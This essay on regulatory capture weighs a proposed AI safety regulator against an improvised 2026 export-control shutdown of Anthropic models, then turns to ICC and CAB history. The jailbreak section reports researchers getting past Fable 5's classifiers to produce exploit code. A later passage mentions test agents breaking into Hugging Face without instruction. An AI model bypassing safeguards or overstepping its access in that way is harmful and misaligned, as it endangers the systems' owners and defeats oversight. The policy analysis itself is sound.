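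Kahn reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft order to create such a body then stalled.

The companies' endorsements don't reveal much about their motives. George Stigler would probably have taken so much enthusiasm from the companies to be regulated as confirmation of his theory, but they had another reason to want a formal process. After the June order against its models, Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. A developer that feared the same treatment would welcome predictable rules even if they gave it no advantage over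 competitors.

The main objection, set out in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process requires. Start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder. The exemption for weaker models partly addresses this, but it depends on a model's capabilities, not its developer's size. A small company that found a cheap way to train an excellent model would have to go through the same review as Google.

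The regulator would also have to decide whether to raise its benchmark as the technology spreads. Raising it each year would keep small developers exempt, but a model that could help build a biological weapon in 2026 will be no safer in 2028 just because better models exist. A regulator that took its mission seriously would therefore have a good reason to leave the benchmark unchanged, at least for the most dangerous capabilities. More and more small companies would then cross it, and the burden on newcomers would grow even if no one had lobbied for it.

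Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, raise a harder problem. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released one, Kimi K3, that came close to the best American models. Hassabis wants developers to help fix serious flaws found after release, but a developer can't fix or recall copies that other people have already downloaded. A strict reviewer might reject an open model and approve a closed one with the same abilities, which would please the companies that sell closed models. Rejecting the open model would count as a safety measure if the ability in question were designing a pathogen, but as protection for those companies if it were writing good advertisements.

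Thomas, who favors a FINRA-style body, would have cloud companies and other American businesses that offer an open-weight model to users bear the cost of ensuring it complies. They would have no vote in the body, but its government supervisor would write the rules for open models. A public registry of models tested at public expense would also spare them some duplicate work. This is fairer than letting their competitors write the rules, but a start-up that builds on a free model would still have obligations that a customer of OpenAI would not.

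The regulator's power to coordinate a slowdown deserves more attention than it has received. Competitors who agree to delay new products would normally risk violating antitrust law, but Thomas's plan includes an exception for safety coordination. In a real emergency, a pause might be the most valuable thing the regulator could do. It would also preserve the leaders' position while it lasted, if it bound everyone who might catch up.

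### FINRA's own record

Critics make both kinds of complaint about FINRA. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, has accused it of putting the brokerages that fund it ahead of investors, and a former head of enforcement said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Kahn also cited a check by SLCG, a consulting firm that advises lawyers in securities cases. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", it labeled none, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it.

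Executives at small brokerages have complained for years that FINRA goes after them because they can't afford to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). The complaint is hard to check, since small firms might simply break more rules. But it has a precedent in stockbrokers' early self-policing, which let larger firms impose costs on smaller ones and lobby for barriers against them, according to *Between Contract and Command*, an article in the Wayne Law Review.

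An AI version of FINRA could do more damage to a company it excluded. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that expulsion from FINRA can already shut a broker out of the securities business, and that a mandatory AI body could decide which firms may compete. Cato would split the work among several specialized testing organizations and let only a government agency block a model.

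### High thresholds and who they spare

Supporters of frontier regulation reply that a law can exempt small companies. California's SB 53, for instance, reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. With that threshold, the start-up in the earlier example, with $100 million in revenue and a $50 million compliance bill, would owe nothing. The leading developers would pay and their smaller competitors would not, which is the reverse of what the theory of capture predicts.

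The reply is strong, especially because complying with the rules costs little compared with competing at the frontier. If a training run costs $1 billion, $50 million of compliance adds 5%, and a company that can't raise the extra $50 million probably couldn't have raised the billion. Thomas makes the same point about the cost of joining his proposed body.

A revenue threshold works less well for companies just above it. One with $501 million in revenue would owe $50 million, or about 10% of its revenue, and might prefer to stop growing or sell itself to Google. Charging by size and phasing in the duties would both help. A threshold also doesn't stop costs from reaching exempt companies indirectly. Thomas would fund his proposed body by charging companies that supply computing power, and they would pass the charge on to every customer, including the smallest.

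Whoever can move the threshold can undo much of this protection. A leading developer that has to comply would want its competitors to comply too, and Thomas warns that incumbents would try to set the threshold in their own favor. He would therefore let the government supervisor set it. Hassabis would leave it to the standards body, which would be funded by industry and have some industry members on its board. This is the part of his plan most likely to turn a safety regulator into a barrier to entry.

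### The money, and a divided industry

AI companies have only recently begun spending substantial sums on lobbying in Washington. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, according to MIT Technology Review's report on the company's disclosures. That was still far less than the roughly $20 million a year that the American Medical Association has spent.

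Campaign money has grown faster. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, according to The Wall Street Journal. It opposes what its backers regard as excessive AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future were therefore partly funding efforts to defeat each other.

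The split follows the companies' commercial interests fairly closely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help China build open-weight models. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have argued for spreading powerful AI widely, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Both sides may still be sincere, but their disagreement makes a united cartel of leading developers less likely than the small number of firms, five to ten, would suggest.

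The leading AI developers can still get results when they want less regulation. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that in May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on AI security he was about to sign, after Zuckerberg, Musk and former White House AI adviser David Sacks all spoke to him within about a day. Musk, who had given $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election, had special access. The final effect of the calls is unclear. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* described the version signed in June as significantly pared back from the shelved draft, while Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* called the two nearly identical.

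### Would developers fight the professions or make deals with them?

If the leading developers have this much influence, they might protect the public from Dean Ball's scenario, in which doctors, lawyers and teachers take over the safety body. Developers lose money when a regulator restricts what their models can do. They would fight any attempt to take a whole model off the market to protect one profession, and they would probably win.

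Leading developers would have less reason to fight narrow rules. A developer waiting for approval of its next model has little reason to quarrel with the regulator over limits on AI algebra lessons that may bring in a tiny part of its revenue. A tutoring start-up with no lobbyist would have the most to lose. Nevada and Illinois restricted AI therapy even though the AI industry is far richer than the therapists.

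Developers also sell to the professions they threaten, which makes a deal possible. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year, with $300 million from people who draft their own contracts with AI and $200 million from law firms. A rule that a lawyer must check every contract would cut the first figure to $100 million and raise the second to $300 million, so the developer would lose $100 million and oppose the rule. But if law firms also had to use certified models, and the certification process drove out smaller suppliers, the developer's sales to law firms might rise to $450 million. Its total would then be $550 million, and it would support the package. Lawyers would keep their work but pay more for software, and their clients and the smaller suppliers would be worse off.

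The figures are invented, and there is no public evidence that leading developers have made such a bargain through a safety regulator. It would also be hard to arrange through a regulator limited to catastrophic risk, because that regulator could certify models but could not require a lawyer to review a contract. A regulator with authority over both the models and their uses could offer each side what it wanted.

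Private deals are already common. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in AI, funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union may be less eager to have chatbots banned from schools when their developers are paying to train its members to use them. News Corp, a publisher with good reason to fear AI, licensed its articles to OpenAI in 2024. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued the deal at more than $250 million over five years.

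Media companies are the leading AI developers' most likely partners for a bargain that does involve regulation. A rule that every developer must pay for the text it trains on would give publishers a new income. OpenAI has already shown that it can afford such payments, but a start-up without $250 million would have much more trouble. The EU AI Office already hears complaints about developers' copyright policies, so the two groups of incumbents could take their proposal there.

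## The view that having no dedicated body is worse

A safety body might end up serving teachers, lawyers or Google, but that is a reason to do without one only if the government would otherwise leave frontier models mostly alone. Supporters of a narrow body think it won't. They expect frightened officials to use whatever law lets them act the same day, even one that Congress wrote to control shipments of sensitive goods, or Congress to pass a sweeping law within a week of a disaster. A body that could act only on listed dangers, by a fixed procedure, would then be more restrained. Supporters' main evidence is the order that the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026.

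### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

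On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers got past those safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

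At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. customers had lost Fable 5. Allied governments that had been using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in critical systems lost access too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports Dean Ball's complaint about their loss of access.

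The shutdown lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations, and on June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's published list of commitments includes earlier access for government testers, quick warnings about serious flaws in its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

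Nobody outside the talks knows which of these promises the government insisted on. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, objected that the two sides had negotiated out of public view. It warned that even justified interventions can do wider harm when their standards are opaque or improvised.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers found one in Fable 5 but disagree about how much it mattered.

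*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets Anthropic's account beside the government's, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner of both parties had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and export controls were the last resort. In the letter, Lutnick named a more specific danger, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use or obtain the models (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

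Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed nothing new. By its account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had only asked the kind of questions a system's defenders would ask.

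Anthropic's tests are the most detailed public evidence on the jailbreak, but they come from the company with the most to gain from the result. Anthropic also says that researchers at the government's testing center examined its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The center could no longer publish its assessments, so the public had only Anthropic's account of what the researchers found.

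The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An administration official told Axios that other models did not worry the government because none had reached Mythos's level. Officials may therefore have cared less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about what else the same trick might unlock in a model with Mythos's underlying abilities. Anthropic's later work suggests that the trick unlocked very little, but officials could hardly have known that when they had first heard of it the night before.

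The episode also made the product slightly worse. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. If Haiku 4.5 really can do the same thing, customers are putting up with those blocked requests for almost no gain in safety.

### Is using a model an export?

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs exports of goods and technology with military uses. Under its rules, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement, without public notice or comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein called the June letter the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model.

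The rules also cover "deemed exports". If an American engineer gives controlled technology to a French colleague in San Francisco, the law treats that as an export to France. This works reasonably well for a model's weights, the billions of numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. But a customer who types a question and gets an answer never receives the weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that calling this a release of technology is a considerable stretch. The Commerce Department had itself said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests many members doubted the existing law covered it.

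The order also reached much further than its stated basis. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the license requirement also covered people with no such connection, such as a Canadian accountant. The department could argue that access may eventually amount to a transfer, because a foreign lab can sometimes copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called the order's backing "novel and uncertain". A company named Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on June 23, a week before the government withdrew it.

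Even if the order was lawful, export law offered no standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to sell. On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had measured them all against one standard, what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. A statute creating a safety body could settle most of those questions before an emergency. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concluded that, without broader AI safety rules, the department might have no option except one-off private orders.

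### Protection, favoritism or a security judgment

The fuller record supports the earlier finding that the order was not protection for a threatened industry. Eighteen days without one model would have done little to help any law firm or publisher.

Other AI companies were the most likely to benefit. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5 throughout, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on it. But Anthropic is also a leading developer, so any gain for OpenAI came at the expense of another large incumbent. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) reported that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, which would be odd if it meant to favor the company. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and sold access to Fable 5 through its cloud business, so it also stood to lose. The motives of the five unnamed callers are unknown. If they turned out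 to be Anthropic's competitors, the order would look more like a favor to rivals.

The condition about risk is partly met. A temporary restriction was defensible given what officials knew that Friday. A worldwide one was much less defensible, because fear of Russian and Chinese intelligence doesn't explain cutting off the British government, or the foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the flaw. In the order's defense, a spy can pose as a citizen of a friendly country, so sorting customers by country would not have caught him.

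The allegation of political punishment is harder to settle. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models without limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk. The company was still fighting that label in court in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. None of this proves that the dispute caused the order. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that officials had considered export controls some weeks earlier, when Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, and had held off once Anthropic revoked that access. Officials therefore seem to have had a continuing worry about who could use the model.

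The most likely explanation is that officials had a sincere security concern, but also distrusted the company and had no fixed standard to check themselves against. The distrust may explain why they acted so fast and so broadly. But the public record can't rule out revenge. Supporters of a dedicated body consider that a large part of the problem, because outsiders can't tell an honest decision from a vindictive one when officials don't have to publish their reasons.

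### What Amodei and Khanna would build

Rozenshtein concluded that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off as national-security assets, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Dario Amodei had asked for something similar two days before the order. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk of those kinds, but the proposal called for protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

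Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* describes how that protection might work. The rules would cover only developers that train models above a set computing threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. Under one option, the agency could act only on a specific violation, not on its own opinion of a model's danger. Violations would include a missing risk report or a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or an independent evaluator. Under another option, the agency would have to go to court for any remedy, with a provisional order available when catastrophe is imminent. Anthropic (2026) also wants the agency to hold all equally capable models to the same standard.

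Under those rules, Amazon's report would have gone to an evaluator before it led to a shutdown, and the agency would have had to ask whether GPT-5.5 could do the same things. A teachers' union would have very little basis for a complaint, since bad algebra lessons are not among the four dangers. Amodei would deal with job losses separately, through measures such as wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, so politicians could help displaced workers without involving the safety agency.

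The design has weak points. Anthropic presents the safeguards as options that legislators can mix and match, so a legislature could adopt the blocking power without the court. Anthropic also expects the list of dangers to need adjusting over time, which lets anyone with a grievance push for additions. An agency that can't act on its own judgment depends heavily on its evaluators, who may be too friendly to the developers they assess. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. The size thresholds weaken that charge because they would exempt most start-ups.

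Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants a far stronger agency. Under Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, as Stan (2026) describes it in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the agency would license both the training and the deployment of frontier models, place auditors inside every frontier lab, and regulate the advanced chips the labs use. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, and self-improving models would be illegal until federal safeguards existed. The closest American parallel is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and has a disputed record.

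Khanna drew on conversations with AI safety nonprofits, and his proposal may suit a world in which extinction is a real possibility. But the June order is a poor argument for it. The complaint about the order was that officials had wide power and few rules, and Khanna's agency would have even wider power. A license to train is the most direct form of entry control, and compulsory insurance would be much harder for a new developer to afford than for Google. The danger of officials improvising their powers is a far better argument for a body like Amodei's than for one like Khanna's.

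Both men would also have trouble insulating an agency from the president. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, wants a five-member AI commission. But he writes in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) that, after a recent Supreme Court decision, Congress probably no longer has the constitutional authority to make one independent. Executive orders in 2025 put even the nuclear commission's rulemaking under White House review, according to AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence*. The people who wrote to Anthropic in June could therefore end up supervising the new body. Limits that a court can enforce would still bind them, so those limits matter more than the agency's formal independence.

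### Has Congress panicked?

Less evidence supports the prediction of panicked legislation than the prediction of improvised orders. On July 23, in the same week that the public learned of the hack by OpenAI's agents, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would give the secretary of homeland security the power to slow or stop a model after consulting two other officials (Office of Representative Lieu, 2026). Fines could reach $20 million a day.

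Although the timing looks hasty, the bill has sponsors from both parties and covers only catastrophic harm, and the House had not voted on it by mid-September. The hack killed nobody. After the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act in about six weeks, and it might pass a law just as quickly after an AI disaster with thousands of victims. If a narrow body already existed by then, legislators could strengthen it, but they could also widen its remit, which is what critics of such a body fear.

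### Could rules against misuse do the job?

Some critics accept that the June order was bad and still don't want a safety body. Kristian Stout, of the International Center for Law & Economics, argued a month earlier in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) that most of the danger lies in particular capabilities and the people who get access to them. He proposed clear rules against specific kinds of misuse and perhaps identity checks for the most sensitive capabilities, like those banks run on new customers. He objected that even private verifiers need licenses, access to confidential systems and the power to withdraw certificates, which would recreate the state's enforcement apparatus. He also feared that central oversight would slow the spread of AI that defends against attacks.

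In a March statement from ICLE (2026), Stout praised the White House's AI framework for its "reliance on existing legal institutions where possible". The Cato Institute similarly argues for general laws that address particular harms, whatever the technology. For example, a swindler who uses a chatbot has still committed fraud, and prosecutors can charge him without a frontier regulator.

Stout's worry about defenders fits the June case well. If Moussouris is right, the government pulled a model off the market because it had helped someone do ordinary security work. But the government did this with existing law, applied to a specific harm, espionage by foreign militaries. Existing laws can be as blunt as a new agency, and companies may find it harder to predict how officials will use them.

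Rules against misuse also work only if there is a misuser the law can reach. An American court can't deter a Russian intelligence service, and damages are little use after a pandemic. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, no customer had told them to. For dangers like these, somebody has to examine the model before the harm occurs. Somebody would also have to decide which capabilities are sensitive enough to need Stout's identity checks. His approach is probably better for fraud, bad advice and most everyday harms, and leaving those to ordinary law would help keep a safety body narrow.

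### A new lever beside the old ones

The most serious objection is that a dedicated body would add a way to stop a model without removing any existing ones. The voluntary testing scheme in the June 2 executive order was expressly not a licensing regime, as the Cato Institute (2026) pointed out. Ten days later the administration used export controls anyway. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials, without any public order. One insider told Axios that companies had learned not to cross the White House, and that this amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

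A statute can do more than an executive order, which a president may ignore or rewrite. Congress could make the new procedure the only lawful way to block a model over catastrophic risk, as one pending federal bill would do for emergencies. An official who used export law for the same purpose would then risk losing in court. No statute can stop an official from making a threatening phone call, but a public finding that a model had passed its tests would make the call harder to justify. That protection would be weak if the president could fire whoever signed the finding.

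Whether the argument works therefore depends on how much the old powers shrink. Suppose an improvised shutdown happens every two years, lasts 18 days and costs customers $100 million a day. Each shutdown costs $1.8 billion, for an average of $900 million a year. Suppose also that a safety body, if it drifted, would impose rules like the contract-review rule on five professions, at a cost of $300 million a year each, or $1.5 billion a year in total.

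If the body halved the number of improvised shutdowns, it would save $450 million a year and would be worth having as long as the chance of such drift stayed below 30%. If officials kept using the old powers nearly as often, and the body cut shutdowns by only a tenth, it would save $90 million and the tolerable chance of drift would fall to 6%. All these figures are invented, and they leave out the catastrophes that a competent body might prevent, which could outweigh everything else. They are also based on the assumption that drift would be permanent, while a shutdown like the one in June would be temporary. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days, partly because the shutdown was so conspicuous that members of Congress, allied governments and customers all complained. A less noticeable rule, such as one requiring a lawyer to sign every AI-drafted will, might last for decades.

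## Did regulators of prices and entry protect old industries from new ones?

Three American agencies protected established companies from new competitors. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) restricted trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads, for about forty years. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) kept new companies off the main airline routes for about as long. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricted cable television for more than ten years because it threatened broadcasters.

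Cable is the closest match to Dean Ball's scenario, because the FCC held back one industry's technology to protect another industry. The CAB kept out airlines that flew the same planes as the ones it let in, so the airline case is more relevant to whether a regulator would protect leading AI developers from start-ups.

### Did the railroads want a regulator?

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887. On the traditional account, farmers and merchants demanded it because railroads abused their monopolies, for example by charging more for a short trip to a town with one line than for a longer trip between cities with several. States had tried to control such rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states couldn't regulate traffic that crossed their borders.

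Kolko (1965), in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, argued that the railroads were the most important advocates of federal regulation. They kept undercutting each other, and their private agreements to stop kept collapsing, so they hoped the federal government would hold rates steady. Harbeson (1967), in a critical article about the book, noted that Kolko had made two large concessions, that the railroads hadn't started the movement for regulation and that no law could have passed without support from shippers, the farmers and merchants who sent goods by rail.

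Investors apparently expected the Act to help the railroads. Prager (1989) found that railroad share prices rose significantly when it passed, and fell in the 1890s when courts took away much of the ICC's power. This is good evidence that the railroads gained, but it can't show that they brought the Act about, which Carpenter and Moss would require before calling it capture. Share prices may also have risen because investors were relieved that Congress hadn't passed something harsher.

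Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast explained in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* how railroads and some of their customers could both have gained. The Act restricted charging more for a short haul than for a longer one over the same line. Suppose a railroad charges $30 to carry a load to a small town, where it has no competitor, and $30 to the city beyond it, where it has several. Before the Act, it could cut only the city rate to $20. Afterward it had to cut both, so starting a price war cost more. Small-town shippers got some protection from high rates and the railroads got fewer price wars, while shippers between big cities lost the benefit of that competition. Poole and Rosenthal later re-examined the votes in Congress and thought legislators' general ideology explained them better than local economic interests did. But the idea that the law served two groups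 at once fits the share prices and the shippers' support better than either simpler explanation.

AI developers, like the railroads, would prefer one federal regulator to many state ones. An Econlib critique of Kolko argued that a business may accept stricter regulation in return for clear, uniform rules. The FRONTIER Act would offer developers that bargain, because it would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). OpenAI could therefore support the bill without expecting the regulator to keep out its competitors.

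### How the ICC came to depend on the railroads

The early ICC often disappointed the railroads, refusing most of the general rate increases they requested between 1911 and 1917. In *The Marasmus of the ICC*, the political scientist Huntington (1952) attributed the agency's later friendliness toward the railroads to its need for political support. Farmers and shippers had defended the ICC in its early years, but they lost interest once it had dealt with the worst abuses. Presidents Harding and Coolidge had little enthusiasm for strict regulation. The railroads were still paying close attention, and the ICC needed their cooperation to do its work.

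Huntington's evidence is uneven. He pointed out that from 1924 to 1945 the ICC kept freight rates higher, relative to 1913, than wholesale prices. In 1945 the freight rate index was 174 and the wholesale price index was 152. He called this gap the price of railroad support. But a railroad's costs don't move in step with the prices of goods like wheat, and the gap had disappeared by 1950.

His account of the lobbying is stronger. In 1950 President Truman sent Congress plans to reorganize several commissions, each giving more control to a chairman whom the president would appoint. Witnesses for the railroads and their allies dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13. Days later, nearly identical plans for two other commissions survived. The railroads also wanted the ICC to take over regulation of competing forms of transport.

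### Trucks under the railroads' agency

The railroads had already succeeded in getting trucks regulated. The ICC reported in 1932 that the demand for truck regulation came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted minimum rates rather than maximum ones. Customers had no serious complaint about high trucking rates. The ICC endorsed regulation anyway, and representatives of the railroad executives helped draft the legislation. Farm organizations, most industrial shippers and most truckers opposed it. The truckers' main association came to support it after the ICC gave assurances that a separate bureau would handle trucks. Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act in 1935, during a depression that had persuaded many people that too much competition was dangerous. The Act also let the ICC limit drivers' hours, so it had a real safety purpose as well as an economic one.

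A trucker now needed a certificate from the ICC to carry most goods for hire across state lines. Existing truckers could claim one under a grandfather clause, but the ICC read the clause narrowly and refused many of them. It gave others certificates restricted to certain territories, customers or goods. For three years the ICC also required truckers to justify rate cuts, while railroads could cut their rates without the same burden of proof.

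Some of the protection came from accounting rules. Huntington reported that truckers had to set rates that covered their full costs, including overhead, while railroads often had to cover only the additional cost of a trip. In a hypothetical case, carrying a load costs a trucker $60 in fuel, wages and wear, plus a $30 share of overhead, and costs a railroad $70 plus a $50 share of overhead. The trucker must charge at least $90, so the railroad can win the business at $80, even though the truck would have used $10 less in fuel, labor and equipment. A technical rule about costs can therefore move business from one industry to another without mentioning either.

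The best measure of what truck regulation cost comes from poultry. The Motor Carrier Act exempted farm products, and in the 1950s court rulings extended the exemption to fresh and frozen dressed poultry. Researchers at the Department of Agriculture found that trucking rates for poultry then fell by about a third. This was close to an experiment because the trucks and roads stayed the same and only the regulation changed, though one commodity can't represent all freight.

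By then, truckers who held certificates had discovered that the rules protected them too. A new trucker had to show that the public needed its service, and existing carriers could object. The economist Nancy Rose found in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation* (1987) that unionized truck drivers earned about 50% more than non-union drivers in the mid-1970s, but less than 30% more after deregulation. In the late 1970s, the trucking companies and the Teamsters, their drivers' union, led the defense of the system, which the railroads had designed to restrain trucks.

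The railroads benefited much less from it. Their share of intercity freight fell from about three-quarters in 1929 to under 40% in 1980. They too needed permission to change rates or close unprofitable lines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Slow Train Coming?* blames federal regulation for nearly ruining them. The institute campaigns for deregulation, but few economists would disagree that by the 1970s the ICC was hurting the industry it had tried to help.

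President Carter appointed commissioners who began admitting more truckers. In 1980 Congress passed a new Motor Carrier Act and the Staggers Rail Act, which removed most of the controls. The number of licensed trucking firms more than doubled within ten years. Congress abolished the ICC in 1995 and gave its few remaining economic duties over railroads to a smaller board.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

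In the 1930s, airlines competed for government mail contracts, sometimes with absurdly low bids. They wanted their own regulator, and their trade association supported the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938. The Act required the new regulator to promote air transport and encourage sound economic conditions in the industry, and gave it power over fares and over who could fly between states. A grandfather clause gave permanent certificates to the 16 airlines already flying the main routes.

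The CAB never let a new airline join these "trunk" carriers after 1938, although 79 companies applied from 1950 onward, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*. The foundation favored free markets, but critics from both parties used the same figure. The CAB admitted many other airlines to smaller markets, and some carriers escaped most regulation, according to the reference article *Civil Aeronautics Board*. A new company could fly charters or serve small towns, but it could not offer regular service between New York and Los Angeles.

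The Board sometimes delayed applications instead of refusing them outright. In 1967 World Airways, a charter company, applied to fly coast to coast at low fares. The Board left the application undecided for about six years, then dismissed it because the evidence had become outdated.

Some airlines needed no permission from the CAB because they flew only within one state. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew in California and Southwest Airlines in Texas, and they gave Senator Edward Kennedy's investigators a way to measure the cost of regulation. *Civil Aeronautics Board Practices and Procedures* (1975), the report of Kennedy's subcommittee, compared fares on routes of similar length:

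| Route | Miles | Who controlled entry and fares | Fare before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco | 338 | California | $18.75 |
| Chicago–Minneapolis | 339 | CAB | $38.89 |
| Dallas–Houston | 239 | Texas | $23.15, or $13.89 on nights and weekends |
| Los Angeles–Las Vegas | 236 | CAB | $28.70 |

The regulated airlines objected that California had good weather and heavy traffic, and that they needed high fares on busy routes to pay for flights to small towns. The economist Theodore Keeler tried to answer such objections by estimating what it would cost to fly each busy route under lighter regulation. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found his method generally valid and adapted it to estimate that lighter regulation would have saved travelers roughly $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year from 1969 to 1974.

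Little of that money became profit, because airlines that couldn't compete on price spent much of it on meals and on extra flights, which left more seats empty. In *The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation* (1986), Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that deregulation benefited travelers by about $6 billion a year and raised airlines' profits by about $2.5 billion. Even so, most of the big airlines opposed it at first, because they knew how to operate under the existing system and some might fail without it.

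By 1974 fares were rising with inflation and the price of fuel, and the CAB had angered young travelers by phasing out their discounts. President Ford's administration drafted a reform bill in 1975. A White House paper from that October, in the Ford Library, describes a plan to remove the limits on airlines' existing routes within five years and then allow only limited entry into new markets. Congress eventually went further with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. President Carter had made the economist Alfred Kahn chairman of the CAB in 1977, and Kahn began approving lower fares and new routes before the Act passed. The Board closed at the end of 1984. Congress could end control of entry and keep control of safety because a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, had taken over air safety in 1958 and continued after the Board closed.

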